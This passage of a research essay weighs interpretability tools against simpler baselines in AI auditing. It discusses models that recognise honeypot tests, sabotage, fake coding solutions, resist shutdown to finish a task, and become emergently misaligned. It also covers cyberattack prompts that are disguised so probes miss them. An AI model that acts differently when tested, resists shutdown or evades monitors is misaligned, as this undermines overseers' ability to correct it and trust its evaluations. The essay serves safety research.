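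The SAE tool helped a lot in one case. Some versions are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the user brings up specific legislation. On one of these, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose latents pointed it towards AI policy. An improvement of this size on one version adds only 0.8 points to the average over 56 versions, so it is easy to miss. On the same version, though, two of the tools that generated their own inputs succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

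Planting a behaviour can also introduce others that are missing from the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that a mistake in their training data had taught many of the models to continue past their own answers and write the user's reply. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they sampled. An agent that reported this behaviour would have been right about the model, but the benchmark would have counted its answer as wrong. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

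### Good evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and immediately made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, the model was given a description of the behaviour and judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these tests did not necessarily improve the agent's results.

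The agent sometimes didn't use the tool it was given. In two thirds of the runs where it could prompt the model to continue plain text, it never did. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

The most instructive failure was on the models that fake solutions to programming problems. The SAE tool reported a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is a relevant clue to anyone who knows what the models do, but the agent didn't know, and it asked general questions about puzzles and coding without checking for hardcoded results. A test in which the judge knows the answer therefore shows only that the clue is present, and gives little evidence about whether an investigator would pick it out from everything else the tool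 reports.

The tools are probably not to blame for all of this. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A low score for the agent with a tool could mean that the tool is uninformative, that its output is badly presented or that the agent is weak, and tests without the agent help to tell these apart. *Pando* also includes such a test. Its SAE scores carried almost no information about the rule even when GPT-5.1 was not involved, so a better investigator probably wouldn't have got much more from them.

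### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Auditors of real models look for behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also scores tools by how much they help an agent predict a model's behaviour, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to unplanted ones.

One reason to doubt these tests is that narrow training leaves unusually obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the training, even on seemingly unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, and that more realistic training with many objectives would leave weaker and more scattered ones.

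Zhong and colleagues reasonably reply that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. If most tools fail on simple rules with clearly labelled fields, they are unlikely to succeed on something harder. On this view, only a tool's failure on planted behaviours is informative. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour produces models most like future ones, so a tool should work on many kinds of model. The tools that read activations did badly by this standard. On average they raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the four kinds of model, made little difference on another, and lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the other two.

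But the reply assumes that planted behaviours are easier to find with any method, which may be false for SAEs. Both *Pando* and AuditBench used SAEs trained on the original model, before any behaviour was planted. Such an SAE is unlikely to contain a latent for an arbitrary rule about used cars, whereas it could have learned one for a behaviour the model picked up during its main training. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the training of some copies, which didn't help the SAE, but they don't report training a new SAE on the finished copies. Their result is therefore strong evidence against using a ready-made SAE on a model that has since had narrow training, but weaker evidence about an SAE trained on the model under audit.

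*How to train your model organism* (2026) found another way that planting a behaviour might make a tool look worse. It retested the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens did better on those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The logit lens worked best on the organisms that had stayed closest to the original model. If natural behaviours come with less damage to a model's other abilities than planted ones do, the logit lens might work better on them. This is speculative, since the correlation could have other causes, but it goes against the assumption that real models are always harder to interpret.

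Drawing conclusions from an auditor's success is even riskier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. That may well be right, but an audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The test also provides no evidence about saboteurs that try to hide, which is the case where an auditor would most need to look inside the model.

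## Reports of interpretability tools used on real problems

AI developers have also described using interpretability tools on models they were about to release, were already serving to users or wanted to understand. Most of these problems have no known answer, so it is harder to tell whether a tool got it right. But unlike benchmarks, these reports can show whether a tool works on a large commercial model and whether anyone acted on the result.

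### Recognising a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a problem with the company's safety tests. Some are honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model took no misaligned actions on 100 of these, but over 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic could have discarded those responses, but that would help only if the model always says so when it recognises a test.

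The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for latents that had become more active on the honeypots during training. Several of them responded to fake or fictional content. The researchers chose four of these, six other SAE latents and four vectors made without an SAE. They made one of those four vectors by taking the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting the activation for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors in turn.

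All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often, and some led to misaligned actions. The highest rate of misaligned actions was 8 to 9%, while most were between 0 and 5%. The claim that measured misalignment rose from 0% to 8% is based on the most effective vector on one set of prompts. Part of that figure may be luck. If all 14 vectors had a true rate of 4%, the highest of 14 measurements on 100 prompts each would average between 7 and 8%.

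The effect is probably real, because steering away from ten random SAE latents produced no misaligned actions. The random latents had the same length as the other SAE vectors, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. This control is weaker for the four sentence-based vectors, because their lengths varied. A vector for "fictional" might also encode something about ethics, which Anthropic considers less likely but can't rule out.

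The result depended heavily on the dataset. Steering produced at most a few misaligned actions on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and none on a test about financial crimes. In longer automated audits, two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour: an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, and the vector from the "fictional" and "real" sentences. The SAE therefore had no obvious advantage for steering, although training it took far more work than writing two sentences. Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by hand and wasn't trying to rank the methods.

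Without steering, the four latents for fake or fictional content only weakly predicted misaligned behaviour in an earlier version of the model. As in AxBench, success at steering did not coincide with success at detection.

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some of the model's improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. Even with the most effective vector, the honeypot rate stayed below Claude Sonnet 4's, which was about 11%. The finding made the test scores less reassuring, and Anthropic recommended that such audits become a standard part of testing before release. The system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.

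### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Training GPT-4o on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to investigate the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced the effect by training the model on bad advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance.

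Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on activations from the model's middle layer. They compared each latent's average activity on 44 questions before and after the extra training and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and selected ten that strongly controlled the malicious answers. The most effective one is active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering away from it suppressed them in the misaligned models. They argue that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice brings them out.

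Wang and colleagues write that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods. This is useful testimony, but it isn't a measured comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another group that found nearly the same direction in the activations of several independently trained misaligned models. That group did not need OpenAI's SAE, which shows that researchers can find a shared direction for the behaviour without one.

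The SAE provided more detail than a single direction would. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Subtracting the average activations of the two models would give only one vector, with all of these effects mixed.

The most effective repair was training the model on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the malicious answers without using the SAE. The toxic persona latent may be more useful for warning of misalignment than for repairing it. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

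The models trained on 5% bad data may not have had a hidden problem. The latent might have detected the bad data before it did any harm, which would still be useful to a developer. But to decide how active the latent must be to trigger a warning, the developer would need to know how much its activity varies across many harmless training runs.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could grade it automatically and could compare the model before and after a short period of narrow training. Because they had also created the misaligned models themselves, the case resembles the tests with planted behaviours, except that they trained the models only to give bad advice and the broader malicious behaviour emerged from that training.

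### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism so they can finish a set of maths problems. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated whether this was evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

In the team's version, the model requests problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. After the third request, a message says that the next request will shut the machine down. The team counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

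| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but it will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The team found the explanation by reading the reasoning the model wrote before acting. When it failed to comply despite being told to, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. The team then tested this explanation by changing the instructions, which produced the third row. The new wording also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer directions about how to comply.

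No failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's own clarified prompts didn't eliminate the resistance, and Google DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than its own. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and also finds that the wording matters. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their general instructions there.

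Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment provides little evidence of self-preservation but doesn't rule it out. A commenter objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is the kind of reasoning people worry about, even if a clear instruction can override it. One of the investigators replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to avoid it. The percentages can't settle this disagreement, because both the commenter and the investigator expect clear instructions to increase compliance.

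The investigation shows that a developer can sometimes explain worrying behaviour with methods that need very few resources, at least when the model writes down its reasoning. It didn't use the model's activations, so it can't show whether a probe or an SAE would have led to the same explanation.

### Probes that screen prompts to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google developed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and where the simpler probes failed. A probe takes much less compute than having a second language model read every prompt, because it uses activations Gemini has already computed.

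The worst failures were on very long prompts, such as a harmful request hidden among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. If the request is 100 tokens long, it contributes about 0.01% of an average over all tokens. An attention-pooled probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but this may not be enough. If it gave each of them 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request would get 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but less than 2% in the 900,000-token one.

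Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts. The last column of the table is their overall error (lower is better), which counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
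|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention-pooled, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Chosen probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Using the highest value risks false alarms, because a long harmless prompt contains hundreds of thousands of chances for one. Another probe, which used the highest-scoring token for each of its components, caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

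Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but their results table gives that probe an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Elsewhere they call the performance comparable, which is more reasonable given the wide error bars. The best solution used the probe for clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it had a lower error than either alone.

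This case has the clearest practical result of the four, because the findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. However, the chosen probe missed 42.5% of the attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### The layers that developers used

Kramár and colleagues took the activations from the layer halfway through the model. They list as a limitation that they did not compare their probes with ones that read every layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that such probes got worse at detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as they used fewer layers.

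In the earlier worked example, extra layers made the dense probe worse, but labels were scarce and the added layers carried no information. A company building a classifier for millions of users can collect far more labels, and its model's other layers may well be informative.

A linear probe that reads every layer still takes little compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Training an all-layer probe may be harder, because Google's researchers couldn't fit the activations for all their long prompts into their chips' memory, even from one layer.

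The SAEs in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o investigations also came from the middle layer. Like the benchmarks, most of these reports therefore can't show what the same tool would have found elsewhere in the model.

### Whether benchmark winners are the tools in use

For detecting a known concept, practice broadly agrees with the controlled comparisons. Google uses dense probes for Gemini, and dense probes beat SAE probes both in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and in DeepMind's test on harmful intent. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Engels and Nanda worked on both the probing study and the Gemini probes, and the Gemini comparison included no SAE probe. Developers may also use dense probes partly because they did better on the benchmarks.

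Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on some of the 113 datasets from the probing study, but this benchmark would have been a poor guide to which dense probe to use. The attention-pooled probe had a median AUC of 0.983 and the chosen design had 0.979, so a researcher might have picked the attention-pooled probe. On long prompts to Gemini, however, the attention-pooled probe missed 88% of attacks, while the chosen design missed 3%. The results differ because the texts in the probing study were short.

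OpenAI's investigation fits the rule from Peng and colleagues that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts. It looks harder to reconcile with AuditBench, where an SAE tool gave an auditing agent little benefit. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues, unlike the agent in AuditBench, knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and had 44 questions that brought it out.

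Anthropic's use of steering is also hard to compare with AxBench, in which prompting worked best. The honeypot experiments compared steering vectors with one another and with random latents, but not with telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was real. That might have made the model more likely to treat the scenario as a test, so steering may well have been the better choice. The shutdown case is easier to compare with other results. Reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt explained most of the behaviour, much as prefilled answers beat tools that read activations in most tests on models with secrets.

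### Which cases get written up

A single good case is enough to show that something is possible. The Claude and GPT-4o cases largely remove what had been a reasonable doubt about whether anyone could train an SAE on a commercial model and use it to change that model's behaviour predictably. They don't show how often such attempts succeed.

Published cases will probably make the success rate look too high, because a team that spends a week on an unhelpful SAE has little reason to write about it. Developers do publish some failures, including DeepMind's negative result on harmful intent. Nobody knows the real percentages, but if a tool helped with 30% of the problems that developers tried it on, and they published 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, then 63% of the published cases would be successes.

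The developer also chooses the problem, and can choose one that suits the tool. Emergent misalignment was easy to reproduce and grade, and researchers could read Gemini's reasoning about shutdown. A problem without these advantages is less likely to become a case report, even if it is more important.

Outsiders can't easily check the reports. The weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 aren't public, so other researchers can't try a different layer or a simpler method on the same activations. The developers also have a commercial interest in some of the conclusions, such as Anthropic's finding that its new model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. The shutdown study is a partial exception, because anyone with access to the models can repeat it with different prompts, and the DeepMind team could compare its results with those of Palisade's experiments.

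Developers could make their reports more informative without releasing any weights. Before starting an investigation, a team could record the problem, the simplest method it plans to try and the result that would count as success. It could then publish the outcome, whatever it is. Even a short list of failed attempts would help readers estimate how often the tools work.

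## Interesting findings and useful tools: how to weigh them

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later decided that it had measured its progress the wrong way. Its December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes how the team works now and urges other researchers to work the same way. Some readers objected that this kind of research would miss the most important discoveries. Both sides mostly accept the same experimental results but disagree about what to do with a finding that doesn't help anyone yet, or with a method that performs worse than a simpler one but might improve.

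### The pragmatic position

The team used to aim for near-complete reverse-engineering, which means working out how a network computes everything it does. It now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That goal usually concerns future models, so the researcher also needs a proxy task on a current one. If the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress such behaviour in a current model that shows it. Success on a good proxy task would make the researcher more confident that she had come closer to the North Star.

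Reconstruction error doesn't meet this standard. The team had reduced it by designing better SAEs, but couldn't say how useful the reduction was. The team had also predicted that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar prompts, and it learned far more by testing this prediction, which turned out to be mostly false.

The main argument for proxy tasks is that researchers easily fool themselves, as Kantamneni and Engels did during the probing study before they found strong baselines. Google DeepMind adds that the test shouldn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. A latent that affects the output and has a plausible label is weaker evidence than a steering vector that makes a model blackmail people more often.

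A project can also start from curiosity, but with a time limit, ideally about two weeks. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task that could confirm her idea. If she can't find one, she can extend the deadline once but should then move on.

In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with the base models they came from. The models mostly predicted the same next tokens. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. When the researchers gave the base model the word "Wait", it continued fairly well. This suggested that the base model might already be able to backtrack but not to identify when to do so. To test this, the researchers generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model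 only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Although the researchers chose this test after forming their hypothesis, the result could still have contradicted it.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting and probes. It welcomes a complex method if the simple ones fail and the complex one succeeds. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk Nanda gave the next day, he said that case studies had strongly influenced his thinking. One case study in the post is the shutdown investigation, which the team ended after explaining the behaviour by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt.

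How much a comparison with baselines matters depends on the claim. A researcher who claims to have a better method has to compare it with the alternatives. If she claims to have understood something, she mainly needs to derive a prediction that isn't obvious and test it.

### The charge of chasing quick wins

The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it people should do. They want part of the field to continue with it, but they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably do something more pragmatic. This argument depends on how many people do each kind of work, which the team admits is hard to tell.

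The team also says the deadline is only a point for making a conscious decision. A researcher can spend a year on one hard problem by trying a series of approaches for two weeks each. This works well for problems where two weeks is enough to see whether an approach is promising. The team accepts that the limit should be longer for work such as designing new architectures.

Part of the disagreement is about how soon research needs to pay off. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. Someone who expects AGI much later has less reason to hurry, although the team argues that frequent feedback speeds up long projects too.

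### The case for understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim in the same month. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture can be misleading. The older aim is more like using a debugger, which shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. This would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it behaves well only because it is scheming.

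He also argues that future models will probably be very different from current ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao also thinks ambitious research already gets good feedback. One test replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another deletes everything outside a circuit, the set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour, and checks whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers needed more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each) to explain how a model works out which of two people a sentence refers to. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

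That is a large improvement, but the team achieved it by training new models to have simple circuits. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests. Such tests are no use for choosing between two methods, though they can show how far the field still has to go.

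A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because a person can't hold all the detail in a model. Even to answer one question with certainty, they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. Gao accepts that the goal may be impossible but argues that the potential benefit justifies the risk. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether each explanation might be valid for only part of the data, with no single explanation covering all of it. The BERT neuron that responded to songs in one dataset and historical events in another suggests that this is a real possibility.

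### Discoveries without a foreseeable use

The best-known objection to the DeepMind post came from a commenter the other participants call Richard. He argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do this before they had their theories. He thinks planning for impact steers people away from such work. One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

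Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about how often curiosity leads to important discoveries, because we remember them for succeeding. To estimate the rate, we would also need to count the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing important. But the two examples show that a rule requiring a foreseeable application would sometimes exclude very valuable work.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, uses Galileo to make a similar point. Galileo built a telescope from Venetian glass and impressed the Senate by showing senators ships fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered moons around Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had a serious purpose, which was to shed light on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added to his account the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

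This version is fairly close to the pragmatic position. Galileo had a large question and a telescope he had already tested on ships, and anyone could check what it showed by waiting for the ships to arrive. He lacked only a practical application. Google DeepMind says that people who want scientific understanding for its own sake have less need of a North Star, but should still test their insights objectively. The dispute is therefore more about which questions are worth asking than about whether the answers need testing.

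Anthropic's researchers have leaned towards exploration. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the company's work at the time as building a foundation, with a focus on superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. More recently, Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, contrasted his approach with the one in the DeepMind post. Google DeepMind reports that his team picks an interesting question and tries many tools until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way.

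One project that Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. After a month or two, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. This gave them their first concrete task, which was to test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind accepts that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere here. It attributes the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to discover, and doubts that most researchers have these advantages.

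### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

A proxy task can become misleading once people optimise for it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies strategically.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a team tries 100 methods on one proxy task. Each method's score is its true value for the larger goal plus a quirk, the amount by which this task happens to suit it. The two vary independently across methods, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best method will score about 3.5 above average, but only half of that will be true value. If the quirks instead have a standard deviation of 3, the best method will score about 7.9 above average,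 and only 0.8 of that will be true value.

Using the proxy still beats choosing a method at random. But repeating the same task won't expose the problem, because the quirk is the same each time. A second task with unrelated quirks would expose it, because the method that won on the first task would score only 1.8 there, or 0.8 in the case with larger quirks. It therefore makes sense to reserve one task solely for checking the final choice.

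Lindsey's team followed a related rule in its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was reasonable to adjust a steering vector until the model stopped recognising tests, but it would have been wrong to adjust it until the model misbehaved as much as possible, because the team wanted to measure the rate of misbehaviour.

Proxies can also stop being useful as models change. Prefilling answers was among the best ways to extract secrets from the models described earlier. A commenter on the DeepMind post expects this to stop working as models become more capable and learn to notice it. He suggests training a model to know about prefilling now, then testing whether methods that read activations do better on it. The post expresses scepticism about exploring such artificial models in general, because researchers may study quirks of the training. But someone replying in the discussion accepted them as a way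 to test one specific property that people expect in future models.

Training a model to score well on an interpretability signal risks rewarding it for evading the signal. A commenter on Gao's post thinks this risk limits how useful pragmatic methods can become, and that deeper understanding may hold up better. Using the signal to choose between finished models is less risky than training on it, but creates some of the same pressure.

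Google DeepMind recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxy tasks by asking what the tasks would miss and trying other data, and that they change a task if it no longer tracks the North Star. It is hard to tell when that has happened, because the models that the North Star concerns don't exist yet. Sometimes it helps to look at how people succeeded as well as how often. In the 2025 auditing game with a hidden goal, the auditors received a dataset containing a small share of suspicious training documents. The DeepMind team noticed that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents, which might not work on a real model.

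Ambitious research has the same problem, since many people optimised reconstruction error, which was also a proxy. Gao expects to find flaws in his own metrics and replace those metrics as the field improves.

### From "no practical gain" to "no true finding"

People sometimes conclude from the poor probing results that SAE latents aren't real features of the model. The results support this strongly only if finding real features would usually have led to a practical gain.

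Suppose a finding has an even chance of being true. Suppose also that true findings of this kind lead to a measurable gain 30% of the time, and that false ones appear to do so 10% of the time, by luck or because the baseline is weak. If no gain appears, the probability that the finding is true becomes

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44

If a gain appears, the probability rises to 0.75. So when most true findings have no immediate use, a practical success is much more informative than a failure.

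A failure is more informative if there was a good reason to expect success. The DeepMind team based its prediction about unfamiliar prompts on the assumptions that the latents matched the model's concepts and that classifiers built from a few such concepts would generalise better. The bad result suggests that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but it doesn't show which. The synthetic tests are better evidence for doubting that SAEs find real features, because most designs explained much of the variance but missed over 90% of the known features.

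A finding can also be convincing without producing a better tool. In another project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers studying false answers found latents that seemed to respond to whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know. Someone who searched for vectors with such effects might find many, so the result was more persuasive because the researchers had found these latents without searching for anything related to refusing. The DeepMind team considers the project more important as evidence that SAEs are useful for exploration than for what it revealed about false answers.

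### From "true finding" to "useful tool"

Suppose a model has one feature for living rooms in English text and another for living rooms in French text. An ideal SAE would have a latent for each. The split between languages would be an interesting fact about the model, but the English latent would still be a bad tool for finding living rooms in French text.

To compare the English latent with a dense probe, suppose each feature separates sentences that mention a living room from other sentences by 3 standard deviations in its own language. The English and French feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the activations have equal, independent noise in every direction. A dense probe trained on English sentences learns the English direction. When a French sentence mentions a living room, its activation moves 3 standard deviations along the French direction, which raises the probe's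 score by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 standard deviations. This overlap does not affect the English latent, because an ideal SAE separates the two features completely.

| Classifier | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| English latent | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Dense probe trained on English | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| English and French latents added together | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dense probe trained on both languages | 0.96 | 0.96 |

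The English latent describes the model more precisely than the English dense probe does, and is a worse classifier for that reason. A researcher who looked only at the French scores would conclude that the SAE had failed, even though it made no mistakes in this example.

The finding still has practical value, because it tells her to collect French examples. Once she does, the dense probe improves from 0.74 to 0.96 in French and slightly beats the two latents. The SAE has then helped to build a better tool without being part of it. (Real latents are at zero on most tokens, so adding the second one might cost less than it does here, and the two latents might do as well as the probe.)

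We can conclude less from the real "living room" latent than this example assumes, because the model might also have a shared feature that the SAE missed. Bau mentions research on meanings that models represent independently of language. A researcher could test for a shared feature by training one dense probe on English sentences and another on French ones at the same layer. If each probe worked almost perfectly in the other language, a shared direction would be more likely. The researcher could then repeat the test at other layers, since the model might combine the languages later on.

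SAEs don't always do worse across languages, either. Google DeepMind cites work on detecting personal information in which SAE classifiers seemed to do better overall but did worse on English-only data. A true finding about how a model represents something is therefore not enough to choose a classifier, and researchers still have to test the classifiers on the data they care about.

### From "not useful now" to "not useful later"

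Interpretability findings have sometimes become useful after a delay. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models. (Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.) He also mentions image models that improved after researchers discovered register tokens, which give a model extra space for internal computations.

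These cases support the general claim that understanding can have practical benefits. But the people who benefited were designing new networks, so the cases give little reason to expect that a classifier that does worse in comparisons today will do better later.

A lack of early success should count more against a method if useful methods usually succeed early. Suppose there was initially a 30% chance that SAEs would eventually become clearly useful for some purpose, and that 10% of methods that never become useful seem to have an early success anyway. The table shows how the 30% should change after several years without an early success.

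| Share of eventually useful methods that succeed early | Chance of eventual usefulness after no early success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 30% |

Nobody knows which row describes interpretability. Gao's view is closest to the last row, since he thinks the field is at an early stage of a very hard problem. The DeepMind team argues that long-term progress usually breaks into smaller steps that researchers can test, which fits the first two rows better. SAEs have also had some successes, in discovery and in the regex study, so the calculation applies only to purposes for which they have had none.

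Kantamneni and Engels take a middle position. They write that many great advances took years to become useful, and that anyone with a promising direction can reasonably keep working on a more ambitious version of SAEs. But they want people to keep this separate from the belief that SAEs are already very useful, for which they see little evidence. They think researchers need to find more successful applications to justify more work on SAEs in their current form.

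Making SAEs larger doesn't seem to be enough alone. Google DeepMind notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that were previously part of the error, but a significant error remains and shows no sign of disappearing. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing across eight SAE designs released over about 14 months. Someone who expects SAEs to become useful later should therefore be able to explain what a future version would do differently and why that would help with the task.

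### Evidence that would justify further investment

The evidence needed to justify an investment depends on its purpose. A company that wants to detect a known kind of prompt should fund SAE classifiers only if they beat well-tuned dense probes on prompts like its own, when both methods have access to the same tokens and a similar choice of layers. Given the current results, SAE classifiers are a poor investment for most companies with this goal.

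Ambitious work needs a different test. Designers of a new kind of SAE could show that it recovers more of the known features in a synthetic model, especially the rare ones, and also in a small real model whose features are mostly known. Lower reconstruction error alone wouldn't be enough. If several new designs in a row recovered no more features than the old ones, that would be a good reason to move funding to other approaches, including Gao's sparse circuits.

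Researchers could also test Gao's debugger argument directly. They could train pairs of models that behave the same on every prompt available to investigators, but where one misbehaves in a situation the investigators can't try. One group of investigators would get an interpretability tool, while the other would get only the models' answers. The second group should do no better than chance at identifying which model will misbehave. If the first group could identify it reliably, the tool would provide information that no amount of prompting could, even if it performed worse than a dense probe on all 113 datasets.
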